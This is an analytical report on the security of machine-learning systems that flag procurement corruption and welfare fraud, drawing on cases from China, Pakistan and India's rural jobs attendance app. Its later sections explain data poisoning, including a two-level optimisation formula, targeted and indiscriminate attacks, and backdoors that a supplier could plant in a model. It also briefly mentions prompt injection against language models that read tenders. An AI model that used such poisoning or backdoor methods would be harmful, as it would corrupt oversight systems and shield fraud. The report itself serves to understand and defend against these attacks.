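# Security and data integrity of machine learning used to monitor corruption and fraud

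## How monitoring with machine learning works, and who would tamper with it

Governments buy roads, medicines and software from private firms, and pay out pensions, benefits and tax refunds, in far more transactions than their inspectors could read. Procurement alone, meaning what public bodies buy from suppliers, comes to about 13% of GDP in the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, according to its *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026). Some of the money is lost to bribery, fraud and bid rigging, where supposed competitors agree beforehand who will win. To help staff choose what to investigate, some authorities now use a monitoring system, which is software that ranks contracts, payments, firms or people by their likelihood of corruption or fraud.

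The simplest of these systems apply rules written by people. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from past cases instead. In supervised learning, the usual variant, experts first label past cases as corrupt or clean, and the algorithm then looks for what distinguishes the two groups, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4.

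These systems analyze records rather than observing bribes directly, and many of the records come from people who may have a reason to distort them. The purchasing office enters the number of bids, the firm uploads its own documents, and an auditor, who may have friends at the office or the firm, decides which finding to record.

### From a tender record to a label

Monitoring starts with data entry. A procurement officer publishes a tender on an electronic portal with an estimated value, a deadline and a list of requirements. Firms upload their bids. The officer then records who bid, how the evaluators scored them, who won and, later, the contract's final cost. In Pakistan, all federal bodies must buy through one such portal, e-PADS, and its operator agreed to pass the data to the national competition authority, according to Business Recorder's *CCP, PPRA sign addendum on e-PADS* (2025).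 A detector that uses those data would therefore depend on what the buying offices entered.

Next, software turns the records into indicators, or red flags. Common ones include a tender with a single bidder, a very short deadline, and a firm that keeps winning from the same buyer. Hungary's Red Flags tool, which the OECD describes, computes 40 indicators from tender notices in the EU's official journal. None of these indicators proves wrongdoing. A single bid may mean favouritism, but the OECD also lists small supplier markets, remote locations, over-complicated tender design and buyers who did too little to find suppliers as possible causes. Indicators also depend on accurate data. If somebody records three bids when only one arrived, the software won't raise the single-bidder flag.

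A model then combines the indicators into a risk score for each case, and cases that score above a threshold are flagged. The threshold depends largely on how many cases the staff can handle. Korea's procurement portal, for example, includes a system that calculates a score for possible bid rigging from the bid price, the number of participants and the procurement method. The OECD reports that a score above a set threshold signals a need to collect more information.

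An investigation prompted by an alert can also uncover corruption in other contracts. 聯合新聞網's *AI抓貪官！浙江工程得標者「反常高分」 揪出多年收賄黑幕*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News, describes a lighting contract in the Chinese city of Jiangshan that drew bids from 26 firms. The winner had no obvious technical advantage, yet its technical score was far above the average, and the local supervision system issued an alert. Investigators found that someone had interfered with the evaluators and that 500,000 yuan had been paid. They also found that, in a separate purchase in 2020, an official named Feng Jiang had written the requirements around one company's product and taken more than 200,000 yuan. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in November 2025.

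The outcome of an investigation becomes a label, the recorded verdict (corrupt or clean) from which the model learns. Assigning a label can require judgment. In the Jiangshan affair, somebody has to decide whether the verdict belongs to the lighting contract, the 2020 purchase or both. A label can also depend on several institutions. Lokmat Times' *CAG calls for use of data, tech to detect unfair practices* reported that India's state auditor said its findings had helped to trigger competition cases, including one that led to an April 2026 order against 17 entities for collusive bidding. If a case stalls between the audit finding and the final order, it may leave no label or the wrong one. A label can therefore differ from the ground truth, which is what actually happened in a case.

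In the last step, the authority retrains the model on recent cases, including those the model itself has scored. U4 recommends doing this periodically because corrupt actors adapt once they know the indicators. But retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the model's scores determine which contracts are investigated, and those investigations produce the labels used to train the next model.

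### A year with 10,000 contracts

Suppose an authority oversees 10,000 contracts a year, of which 200 are rigged. It has enough staff to audit 300 contracts, and it chooses the 300 with the highest risk scores. The auditors find that 120 of these are rigged, and we assume for simplicity that their verdicts are always right.

| | Rigged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and audited | 120 | 180 | 300 |
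| Not flagged | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of corrupt cases that the system flags, is 120 / 200 = 60%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are corrupt, is 120 / 300 = 40%. The 180 clean contracts that auditors checked are false positives, and the 80 rigged contracts that they did not check are false negatives.

This result is respectable compared with random audits, which inspect contracts chosen by lot regardless of their scores. A random audit finds a rigged contract 2% of the time, so 300 of them would find about six. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a system that never flagged anything would classify 98% of the contracts correctly.

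Published accuracy rates should be converted into numbers of contracts in the same way. The OECD cites a study of 1.54 million Mexican contracts in which a model correctly classified 88% of corrupt contracts and 94% of clean ones. If those rates carried over to the 10,000 contracts, the model would catch 176 of the 200 rigged ones and raise 588 false alarms, a precision of 23%. The authority would need 764 audits to check every flagged contract, but it has capacity for only 300.

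The year also yields 300 labels, but they are not a representative sample, because they cover only contracts that the current model flagged as suspicious. Forty per cent of the labelled contracts are rigged, compared with 2% of all contracts. The authority has learned nothing about the other 9,700. If it labels them all as clean for the next round of training, the model will be trained on 80 rigged contracts marked as honest. The authority can calculate precision from the audit files, but not recall, because that requires the total number of rigged contracts, which is known to be 200 only because this example is made up.

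### Where such systems stand in 2026

Adoption is more limited than announcements suggest. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 16 of 40 countries used data analytics to monitor integrity risks in procurement, and three used AI. Competition authorities are more active. *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* (Schrepel and Ribera Martinez, 2026) collects accounts from 30 of them. Some now report precision, recall and false-positive rates, which earlier editions almost never included. Poor access to data hinders deployment more than technical limitations do.

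China has the most ambitious timetable of the three countries considered here. On 10 February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning body, and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public tendering. They cover 20 uses in six stages, from drafting the tender to supervision afterwards, according to *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026). Some provinces and cities are to have the main uses, including the detection of bid rigging, running before 2027 begins, and the rest of the country has until the end of that year. Local governments should build shared datasets and update their models regularly, according to *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering* (Werner, 2026). Under the guidelines, AI conclusions do not replace the independent judgement of the people involved,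 and algorithms must go through registration, review and security checks, according to Swissinfo's *China presenta una hoja de ruta para integrar la IA*. A spokesperson for the Commission, however, had described the goal as "AI-led review with human assistance" (Zhu, 2026).

The public trading centre in the city of Hefei already uses a language model to check tenders. It built the model with the company iFLYTEK in 2024 and trained it on 82.9 terabytes of data, including past tenders and bids. People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* relays official figures that the system has checked about 36,000 tender documents since the start of 2025, found 3,264 questionable clauses, and issued alerts that helped solve 324 collusion cases. In a sewer project, the model found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two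 supposedly independent bids. Experts who later reviewed 657 projects agreed unanimously with the system in 91.17% of them. That percentage measures agreement between reviewers and software, not precision or recall, and the article doesn't give the number of false alarms or undetected cartels. The article comes from a state outlet and relies on claims by the people who run the system.

Pakistan's Bid-Rigging Detection System is not running yet. It is meant to find patterns such as bid rotation, where firms take turns to win, and cover bidding, where some firms submit bids designed to lose. The chairman of the Competition Commission of Pakistan told Arab News that design and initial testing were complete and that staff were still connecting the system to the procurement authorities and the corporate registry. PPI News Agency's *CCP Uses Artificial Intelligence To Detect Over 200 Competition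 Law Violations* describes procurement monitoring as if it were already happening and reports 212 potential cases in two years. Of those, 124 concerned deceptive marketing, 58 were mergers, and only 25 fell under cartels and trade abuse. The chairman's account is more specific and is the better guide to the system's status. According to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan uses AI to Crack Down on Bid Rigging in Government Contracts*, the Commission has also said that an alert will not count as proof of a cartel and that each flagged case will need separate evidence.

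India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor, said in May 2026 that his office was deploying machine learning to analyse data in full. He said its modernised systems would pick out rotating winners, clusters of vendors and abnormally similar prices, with near real-time cartel indicators as a longer-term vision (ABP Live, *CAG Develops AI Tool To Spot Fraud, Cartels In Government Contracts*). The office's non-binding call for expressions of interest, *Establishment of a Sovereign AI & Data Platform with Agentic AI Applications* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2026), is more modest. It mentions pilots, and the four first applications it names cover pension files, tax returns, supplementary financial statements, and the accounts of public companies and local bodies, but not procurement cartels.

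The Indian document does, however, treat manipulation as a design problem. It calls for dataset lineage, fine-grained access rights and tamper-proof logs. Together these support provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from, who entered it and who changed it. The document also calls for a defence against prompt injection, in which text is placed in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection is a threat wherever language models read tenders, as they do in Hefei.

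### Three points of attack

One of the 200 rigged contracts is a road job for which only the favoured firm submitted a bid. There are at least three ways to keep auditors from examining it, or a similar contract next year.

- Somebody in the purchasing office enters three bids instead of one. This is input falsification: entering false records about a case, so that the system judges something that did not happen. It strikes at the start of the chain, before the indicators.
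- The favoured firm asks two friendly companies to submit bids that are meant to lose. The record now says three bids, and three bids did arrive. This is evasion, shaping a case so that an already trained model scores it as clean. Nobody has to touch the database.
- An auditor opens the file, finds the arrangement and writes "clean", or somebody alters old records before the next training run. This is data poisoning: altering or adding training records or labels so that the model learns a wrong rule. It works through the labels and the retraining, and the damage falls on later cases.

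Input falsification, data poisoning and evasion can overlap. A false bid count entered to protect one contract falsifies an input, and if the authority later trains a model on its archived records, the same entry also poisons the training data, whether or not the person who entered it foresaw this. Forged documents can serve either input falsification or evasion, depending on whether they misstate facts or merely remove the traces that a model responds to. Some tampering fits none of the three terms. An administrator who deletes a flag or raises the threshold changes the system itself, not the data.

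### Who could do it

The people who might attempt any of this differ mostly in their access. In outline, and with local variations:

| Attacker | Can typically see | Can typically change | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder | Tender documents, published awards, own bid, allies' bids | Own prices and documents, company structure, choice of partners | Evasion; forged documents |
| Official who enters data | The full file on own tenders; often which of them drew an audit | Bid counts, dates, requirements, size and timing of the tender | Input falsification; evasion |
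| Auditor | Flags, scores and evidence in assigned cases | The verdict, and so the label | Data poisoning |
| System administrator | Databases, user accounts, logs, perhaps the model | Stored records, labels, scores, thresholds, the logs themselves | Any of the three, or direct changes to the system |
| Supplier | Model design, code, often the training data | Choice of indicators, training, every later update | Data poisoning; a blind spot built into the model |
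| Outside hacker | Whatever a stolen account can read | Whatever a stolen account can write | Depends on the account |

The bidder has the strongest motive in this list but the weakest access, and so has reason to buy help from insiders. U4 cites a warning from Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, that an official who knows which behaviour raises a flag can sell that knowledge to people who want to avoid one. A bidder with an accomplice in the purchasing office can falsify the record as well as the bid, and if an auditor is also helping, the bidder can escape the consequences of being flagged.

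Influence over a system's design is rarer but more valuable. U4 cites work by Köbis and colleagues on algorithmic capture, in which powerful people manipulate a procurement system once, during setup, and well-connected firms benefit for years. Capture becomes more valuable as a government gives the software more authority, and Albania has gone as far as giving its procurement system, Diella, the title of minister. According to U4's review, automating human steps reduces the chances for petty corruption but also leaves fewer people who might notice a compromised system misclassifying cases at scale.

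The table lists outside hackers last because insiders with valid passwords can do, during their normal work, most of what hackers would have to break in to do. Authorised users have already entered false data, for example by uploading bogus photographs to India's attendance system for rural public works.

### Why a spam filter is a poor comparison

Much of the thinking about attacks on machine learning comes from work on spam filters and image recognition. Corruption monitoring lacks three conditions that hold in those two fields.

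Labels are much scarcer for corruption than for spam. A large mail service constantly collects verdicts from its users, so a few dozen false ones have little effect. The authority in the example gets 300 labels a year. If ten auditors share the work equally, each of them writes 30, a tenth of the labels the model will learn from for that year's cases.

Ground truth is also easy to obtain in the older fields. People who receive an advertisement for pills can tell that it is spam, and anyone can check whether a photograph shows a cat. Rigged contracts are harder to identify because they look like legitimate ones. *Rigged bids, real costs*, from the British competition authority (CMA), cites research suggesting that authorities detect fewer than one fifth of cartels. If the 120 rigged contracts found in the example were a fifth of the true total, there would be 600 of them, and a recall that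 looked like 60% would be 20%. The audit files would look the same in either case, so true recall can't be measured from them, and an attack that hid another 20 contracts would not show up as a drop in recall.

The third condition is the most specific to this field. In procurement, the monitored body often supplies the data on which the system judges it, and sometimes influences the verdicts too. Spammers, by comparison, write the message but do not run the mailbox or press the "report spam" button. Brazil's MARA, which calculates corruption scores for individual civil servants, illustrates how this can cause problems even without an attacker. Its developers trained it on people whom the state had caught and punished. Critics cited by U4 object that the scores therefore concentrate on staff of agencies with robust internal oversight. An agency that never investigates anyone contributes no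 positive labels, so its staff look clean and it has an incentive not to investigate.

### Error, gaps and lies

Most bad data in these systems is not caused by sabotage. Shukla (2026) notes in *Integrating AI and Machine Learning Technique in IT Audit* that audits of Indian government systems often find fragmented data and weak controls. Pakistan's portal is due to be linked to tax records, the identity database and audit systems by June 2027, and fully integrated in the provinces by December 2028, according to Geo News' *Govt assures IMF of introducing new procurement rules by June*. Until then, software that depends on the portal will miss some connections between firms, even though nobody has hidden them.

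Ordinary errors and deliberate falsification can look identical in a single record, such as one that lists three bids when there was only one. Across many records, mistakes occur more or less regardless of who benefits, though understaffed offices make more of them. False entries are concentrated in the contracts that somebody wants to protect, and they nearly always lower the risk score. An examiner who suspects falsification should therefore check whose contracts contain the errors and whether they mostly raise or lower the risk score.

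The usual measure of data quality, the share of wrong records, does not show how many rigged contracts are affected. Suppose 200 of 10,000 contracts are rigged, and clerks mistype the bid count at random in 500 of the 10,000 records. The error rate is 5%, and about ten rigged contracts will have a wrong count. If the clerks make no mistakes but officials falsify the count on ten rigged contracts, about as many rigged contracts are affected, but the error rate is only 0.1%. One lesson U4 draws from the experience of Portugal's Court of Auditors is that better validation may involve automatically cross-referencing datasets with outside sources. Such checks can catch both kinds of wrong entry, but officials who falsify records, unlike clerks who mistype them, can study the check and try again.

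## False records at the point where data is entered

India's rural jobs scheme has tightened its checks several times since 2022 as people found ways around them. The scheme pays villagers for unskilled work such as clearing drains, at up to 326 rupees a day according to DT Next's *Ramanathapuram*. It started in 2006 and became known as MGNREGS, and a successor called VB-G RAM G replaced it on 1 July 2026, according to The Tribune's *'How many sins will BJP commit in Ram's name'*. The simplest way to steal from it is to add names to the muster roll, a worksite's attendance list, and collect wages for people who never came.

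To prevent this, the Ministry of Rural Development launched a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), in 2021. The app recorded attendance and did not rank anyone by risk, but a risk model or human inspector would have to rely on its records. Machine learning was later used to assess the photographs.

### What the photographs could establish

The app became compulsory on 1 January 2023 for all works except those for individual beneficiaries, according to the Ministry of Rural Development's *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament. The worksite supervisor photographs the workers at the start of the day and again four hours later, according to The Telegraph. Each photograph carries a time stamp and a geotag (the phone's coordinates). By late July 2025, 95.59% of that financial year's attendance had been recorded through the app.

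An upload that passes these checks shows that a phone submitted an image with an acceptable time and place attached, but the people in the image may not be those on the muster roll, and they may not have done any work after it was taken. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a research and advocacy group, writes in The Wire that the app accepted any picture, even one of a tree or a blank wall. However, in another parliamentary answer, *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025), the ministry listed eye-blink and head-count features among its improvements. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those features were not yet in general use.

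The supervisors who take the photographs work at the level of the village council, which used to keep the attendance register on paper. They are in much the same position as a purchasing officer who enters the number of bids on his own tender.

### The letter of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the ministry wrote to the states that people were misusing or manipulating the app. Down to Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the seven kinds of misuse in the letter:

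1. photographs that had nothing to do with the work
2. older photographs in place of live ones
3. a recorded number of workers that differed from the number on site
4. inconsistent figures for men and women
5. the same photograph of workers on several muster rolls
6. morning and afternoon photographs that did not match
7. no afternoon photograph at all

A missing afternoon photograph may mean only that the phone had no signal, so the list covers possible mishaps as well as apparent deception. The letter warned of "potential misuse of public funds", which does not establish that money was lost.

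Much of the evidence was already in the ministry's files. If a muster roll lists 40 workers and the attached photograph shows 12, anyone who opens both can see that they don't match. But according to Buddha, there was no mechanism for checking the huge number of photographs that came in every day.

The ministry responded by requiring manual checks of the photographs. Village councils had to check 100%, blocks (the administrative level above the village) 20%, districts 10% and states 5%. Monitoring cells made up of existing staff were to do the checks daily.

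If the three higher levels each sample photographs at random and independently, the chance that none of them checks a given photograph is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%, so the village council would be the only body to see most of the photographs. But six days of false attendance require 12 photographs, and the chance that the higher levels check none of them is only about 1%. In theory, then, the sampling is quite strong, but it fails if staff don't have time to check the photographs or if they approve false ones anyway. Buddha expects staff to lack the time, since worksites in some tribal areas generate thousands of photographs a day in summer and the ministry provided no extra staff. Civil society groups told The Telegraph that full checking was "not feasible".

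Three weeks after the letter, the ministry told parliament that nobody had reported any discrepancy between the app and the physical muster rolls. However, The Telegraph reports that village councils stopped keeping physical attendance in January 2023. Where they did stop, there was no paper record to check the app against, so the lack of reported discrepancies is weak evidence that the app was accurate.

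### Faces, duplicates and cloned apps

In March 2026 the ministry introduced face authentication, in which software compares a worker's face with a verified identity record. From 1 March, muster rolls in the state of Chhattisgarh could include only workers who had completed an electronic identity check, according to a March 2026 report by the news outlet ETV Bharat. Individual photographs have since replaced group pictures, according to Amar Ujala's *Bahraich News* (2026). These changes should prevent people from claiming a day's wage with a photograph of a tree or a stranger.

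By August 2026, officials had also found copied photographs among the face authentications. The ministry discussed about 256,000 cases of photo duplication in the state of Rajasthan at a meeting on 21 August, according to *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Jaisalmer*, a report from the news agency ANI published by Rediff. About 205,000 of them, or 80%, came from one district, Jaisalmer.

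Officials counted the duplicates, but they only suspect organised fraud worth tens of millions of rupees in one part of the district. A duplicate suggests that somebody reused an image, but it does not prove that the worker was absent or that the state paid a false wage. Random software errors would be spread more evenly, so the concentration in one district counts against them, although a fault in that district's phones or uploads could also produce a cluster.

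Officials in several states also suspect supervisors of using cloned, unauthorised copies of the official app. The suspicion predates face authentication. In August 2025, Jammu and Kashmir's rural development department warned that such copies were on sale and filed a police complaint, according to Rising Kashmir's *RDD warns against fake MGNREGA Apps, registers FIR*.

In the best-documented case, an official visited two worksites in the village council of Karmawa, Bihar, on 18 October 2026 and found nobody working (Raj 2026, ETV Bharat). The app had recorded 133 workers a day at one site since 11 October and 48 a day at the other since 15 October, a total of 1,256 days of labour. The visit confirmed that the sites were empty that day, but officials only suspect that the earlier entries were also false and that a cloned app produced them. The police case against three people was one day old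 when Raj's report appeared.

Block officials in the Siddharthnagar district of Uttar Pradesh approved photographs from four villages that were listed as duplicates, and an AI check later exposed the repetition, according to Jagran's *एआई ने पकड़ी 'VB G-RAM G' में चल रही गड़बड़ी*. The district's chief development officer said that the officials could have rejected the pictures and that their approval cast doubt on their motives. He said he had asked for the senior official to be relieved of his post.

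The evidence from Ghazipur, in the same state, is weaker. A second Jagran article reports that one employee recorded 222 workers in a village council where the usual limit is said to be 40 a day. It attributes the entries, which began on 22 November, to a cloned app. The figure is unusual enough to justify a site visit, but it does not prove fraud. The district's labour commissioner said only that the state's checks had caught some earlier cases before any money was paid, and that those responsible received warnings.

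The largest figures come from the Congress party, which is in opposition nationally and in Uttar Pradesh. It alleges false attendance in nine districts of that state, including 1,224 labourers in Ayodhya over three days in September and 5,587 in Sambhal, according to Hindustan Times' *UP Congress chief slams BJP over VB G RAM G 'attendance fraud'*. The party put the wages at about 337,000 and 1.6 million rupees respectively, or 275 to 286 rupees per labourer. That is roughly one day's pay, so the sums are at least consistent with the headcounts. Officials have reported cases in two of the districts it named, Ghazipur and Chandauli. Congress has a political interest in the allegations because the governing BJP replaced a jobs law that a Congress-led government had passed.

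### Liveness detection and photo de-duplication

On 23 October 2026 the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched a new version of the NMMS app, developed with the engineering institute IIT Madras. Daily Excelsior's *Chouhan launches upgraded NMMS app to curb fake attendance* lists liveness detection, security checks on the phone and safeguards against cloning among its additions. A separate system looks for repeated photographs.

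Liveness detection is meant to establish that the camera is pointed at a living person rather than a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* describes a second problem, which is that an image may reach the system without having come from the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers fakes in front of a camera and CEN/TS 18099 covers images that bypass it, so passing a test for one does not establish protection against the other. Haider works for a vendor of identity checks, but the distinction doesn't depend on his product. Testing for images that bypass the camera is still maturing, according to a laboratory expert cited in Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. An authority that buys "liveness detection" should therefore ask the vendor which of the two problems it has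 tested for. The Indian app's phone checks and cloning safeguards are aimed at the bypass problem, though only independent tests could show how well they work.

Photo de-duplication compares new photographs with earlier ones and flags pairs that are too similar. The software has to distinguish a reused photograph from a new one of the same person, which is hard because honest attendance also produces similar pictures. A labourer who spends six days on the same ditch is photographed 12 times, perhaps in the same shirt.

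The number of comparisons also grows quickly. A site with 100 workers produces 1,200 individual photographs in six days, which makes 719,400 possible pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, it would raise about seven false alarms at that site. A stricter definition of "too similar" would reduce the false alarms but miss more real duplicates.

The new procedure also holds wage lists and transfer orders until somebody has verified the flagged entries, so a reviewer can stop a false claim before it is paid. But a wage list can cover many people, and a suspect photograph of one person might delay everybody's pay.

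It is too early to say whether the new version works. The Ghazipur entries date from a month after the launch, but states may not all have switched at once. Chhattisgarh had not yet introduced it when Naidunia's *छत्तीसगढ़ में अब एप से फर्जी हाजिरी पर लगेगी रोक* reported the launch. False attendance in November would therefore not by itself show that the new safeguards had failed.

### Why the fraud keeps moving

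The ministry wants to know whether a particular person did a particular amount of work. A phone can't measure that, so each check measures a proxy that usually accompanies work and is easier to observe. DT Next reports that bank transfers replaced cash handed out through village leaders, and that group photographs, pictures twice a day and location data were added later. After complaints that officials were uploading stored pictures from elsewhere, workers in the Ramanathapuram district of Tamil Nadu also had to have their irises scanned.

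| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Money went to a registered account | Whether the account holder worked, or kept the money |
| Geotagged, time-stamped photograph | An image arrived with a time and a place | Who is in it, and whether it is new |
| Face authentication | The face matches a registered worker | Whether the worker was there at that moment |
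| Liveness detection and phone checks | A living person faced a real camera | Whether that person then worked |
| Photo de-duplication | The image is not a copy of an earlier one | Whether a new image shows real attendance |
| Measurement of finished work | An engineer recorded a quantity | Who did the work, and whether the figure is honest |

Fraud tends to shift to whatever the current check doesn't cover, but each check can still make cheating more expensive. Reusing a picture costs nothing, whereas a living, registered worker has to turn up twice a day and will probably want a share of the wage. If that share is half of a 326-rupee wage, the organiser keeps 163 rupees, and another person knows about the fraud.

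The last check in the table is very important to the ministry's defence of the system. Chouhan said that engineers physically measure the finished work and that wages are calculated from those measurements, not from attendance alone. Of the six checks, this one comes closest to measuring what the ministry wants to know, but a person still has to record the measurement and could enter a false one.

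A dispute in Rajasthan's forest department, which concerns plantations rather than the jobs scheme, shows how that can go wrong. According to The Indian Express' *15 months & counting, Rajasthan Forest Department sits on its probe*, an enquiry in February 2025 alleged that officials and village committee members had illegally withdrawn more than 150 million rupees using invented labour records and manipulated measurement books. A second enquiry, in March 2026, concluded that the case did not merit referral to the anti-corruption bureau because most payments had gone through banks. A senior forest officer objected that bank transfers "do not establish that genuine workers received the money". The department then set up a committee to examine the differences between the two reports. The officer's objection is sound, because a transfer shows which account first received the money but not whether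 anyone did the work.

Visiting a worksite avoids most of these proxies. Aaj Tak's *कागजों पर तालाब, मुर्दों के नाम पर पेमेंट, बिचौलियों की अंधेरगर्दी* reports that in January 2026, before face authentication, reporters found nobody at a site in the Maharajganj district of Uttar Pradesh where 13 muster rolls listed more than 100 workers. A representative of the village head said about 50 people had worked and had left early because of a festival. The reporters saw no trace of work that day, which makes the explanation doubtful, but one visit cannot show who was there in the morning. If repeated, unannounced visits also found nobody, that would be harder to explain away, which is one reason random audits matter.

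### Authentic records and true records

A record is authentic if it comes from the person, device and time it names, and nobody has altered it since. It is true if what it states actually happened. Many technical protections for data, including provenance and tamper-evident logs, support authenticity.

Software that checks for duplicate photographs can pass a fraudulent work site and flag an honest one. Suppose a supervisor uses the official app on a registered phone to take live pictures of 40 registered workers, who arrive for each photograph but do no work in between. The attendance record is authentic, so the software would pass it, but it falsely shows 40 people at work. Now suppose that 40 people really do work all day at a site, but the phone's camera breaks at noon and the supervisor resubmits the morning picture as the afternoon one. The software would flag the duplicate even though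 the attendance figure is correct.

A risk model that uses attendance data could make the same mistake. A well-run worksite produces matching faces, punctual uploads and complete sets of photographs, so a site that stages them is likely to get a low risk score. Using those records as clean cases in training would also poison the next model.

Even the identity of the person who enters the data may be uncertain. In Karmawa, investigators said one of the accused was using the phone number registered to the official supervisor. In that case, the login would not show who was using the account.

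Informatics' *NMMS App* (2025), from the Indian government's IT agency, claims that geotagged, time-stamped photographs strengthen the authenticity of worksite data and guarantee that reported participation "reflects reality on the ground". The claim about authenticity is reasonable, but the guarantee does not follow from it. The text appeared three months after the ministry's letter listed seven ways the data went wrong.

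### Honest workers who fail the check

The July 2025 letter made the photographs a condition of pay. A worker with only one of the day's two pictures would receive half a day's wage, and a worker with neither would receive nothing. Supervisors take and upload the pictures, so the workers who would lose pay do not control the phone.

Buddha mainly objects that this changes what the scheme pays for. Wages used to depend on the amount of work completed, so half the task earned half the wage. Under the 2025 rules, a labourer who finished the whole task could still lose half the day's pay, or all of it, because an upload failed. Workers can view the uploaded photographs for 15 days, but many lack the smartphone or the skills to do so. He wants the ministry to suspend the app and reports that civil society groups have asked for paper muster rolls and social audits that cover the app's records.

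Such complaints go back to the start of compulsory use. In 2023, workers in several states said they had gone unpaid because they could not upload photographs, due to poor connections or a lack of technical knowledge, and a parliamentary committee asked the ministry for an explanation, according to Parfore's *Parliamentary standing panel questions new attendance and payment systems for MGNREGS workers*.

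Face authentication introduced new failures. In Telangana state, the app rejected people because of beards, shaved heads, age, shadows and faces changed by fever, according to an April 2026 report by ETV Bharat. A widow with small eyes, who depends on the scheme and on farm work, said the app would not register her photograph. In Ramanathapuram, labourers went home without work when the iris scanner failed. Officials there promised the problems would end once the system was fully in place.

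When most claims are honest, even a check with a modest failure rate can reject more honest claims than false ones. Deccan Herald's *AI Attendance India*, an opinion article, cites a parliamentary committee that found authentication failure rates of 8 to 17% among workers on the jobs scheme in two states. Those rates aren't specific to the face check, and some of the failures may have been single attempts that succeeded on a second try. But suppose that 50 of 1,000 attendance claims are false and a check catches 45 of them. If it also rejects 8% of the honest claims, it would reject 76 of them, and at 17% it would reject about 162.

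The ministry replies that nobody has to lose work or wages. Supervisors can record attendance offline and upload it later, and officials can grant exemptions, a power the ministry moved from the district to the block. In July 2025 it told parliament that it was not aware of any case of lost work or wages, and that its central grievance system had received 95 complaints about the app, of which 57 had been dealt with. The 2026 version keeps offline recording and has an exception procedure for elderly people, people with disabilities and those with technical difficulties.

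Offline recording answers part of the criticism, and Buddha acknowledges that supervisors can take pictures without a connection. The number of complaints is less persuasive, because people who can't check their attendance online are unlikely to file a grievance online. Measuring the work also doesn't fully answer the objection about pay. It helps prevent people from being paid on the basis of a photograph alone, but under the 2025 rules workers needed both the photographs and the finished task to be paid.

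The exceptions can also let in false records. Chouhan said that workers had put in nearly 460 million days of labour since 1 July 2026, about 400 million of them recorded through face authentication. The remaining 60 million or so, about 13%, did not go through the strictest check. Some of those entries may be false, so inspectors have good reason to sample them. Ending the exceptions would shut out the people they were made for. The Deccan Herald article makes a better proposal, that a failed scan should lead to a review by a person rather than a wage deduction.

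Attendance data does not show the harm to people who are never offered work, because they are not on a muster roll and never undergo a face check. Buddha reports that officials in the Nallamala forest, home to the Chenchu people, stopped offering work under the scheme because they feared being liable for wages when the app failed.

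## False labels and poisoned training data

A false verdict by an auditor can do more lasting damage than a staged photograph, which misleads a monitoring system about one worker on one day. Once the model is retrained on the false verdict, it applies what it learned to contracts the auditor never examined. Someone who changes a few verdicts this year may therefore distort next year's results without falsifying anything else.

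### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Poisoning has two levels because the attacker acts first and the authority then trains its model on the result. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers on the subject and brought the attacks under one two-level formula. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

max over D′ in A(D) of G(θ̂(D′)),

where θ̂(D′) = arg min over θ of L(θ; D′).

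D is the honest training set, A(D) is the set of all altered versions the attacker can produce, and D′ is the version the attacker picks. θ is the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to a single bid or a short deadline. L is the training loss, which grows as the model reproduces the labels less well. The second line describes ordinary training, in which the authority chooses the parameters θ̂ that fit the data it has. G is the attacker's gain from the trained model.

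The attacker picks the changes that bring the most profit, given that the authority will then fit its model to the changed data as well as it can. The authority makes no mistake in fitting the model, but a closer fit to the labels may only mean that the model reproduces the false ones more accurately.

Finding the most effective set of changes to the training data is hard, because the attacker would need to know the data and the algorithm and train a new model for every set considered. Attackers who lack that knowledge can experiment on a substitute model. A bribed inspector only has to guess that fewer guilty verdicts against a group of contracts will lower the scores of similar ones.

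The type of attack depends on G. If G counts errors over all future cases, the attacker wants to degrade the whole model, which researchers call an indiscriminate attack. If G counts only the contracts of one firm or region that fall below the threshold, the attack is targeted, and the attacker would rather leave the rest of the model intact. A corrupt official has good reason to prefer a targeted attack, because people tend to repair a system that is visibly failing. An indiscriminate attack would suit somebody who wants the monitoring abolished, because auditors who spend all year on false alarms will probably ask for it to end.

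Cinà and colleagues also cover backdoors, where the attacker trains the model to misclassify any case that carries a particular mark. A supplier who trains the model can plant a backdoor more easily than an inspector who writes a few verdicts.

### Twenty-four verdicts

The authority in the earlier example audits 300 contracts a year and finds 120 rigged. Suppose a single inspector handles all 60 contracts in one region, and 30 of those are rigged. If the inspector takes a bribe to label 24 of the 30 as clean, the region's recorded rate of rigging falls from 50% to 10%, although only 8% of the authority's labels have changed.

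Honest mistakes on the same scale would do much less harm to the region's rate:

| | Labels changed | Recorded as rigged, all 300 | Recorded as rigged, the region's 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 24 random errors | 8% | about 42% | about 50% |
| 24 bribed verdicts | 8% | 32% | 10% |

The middle row shows the case where errors affect guilty and clean contracts alike. About five of the 24 errors would then fall in the region, and they would roughly cancel out because half of the region's audited contracts are rigged. The bribed verdicts don't cancel out, because they are all wrong in the same direction and all fall in the region.

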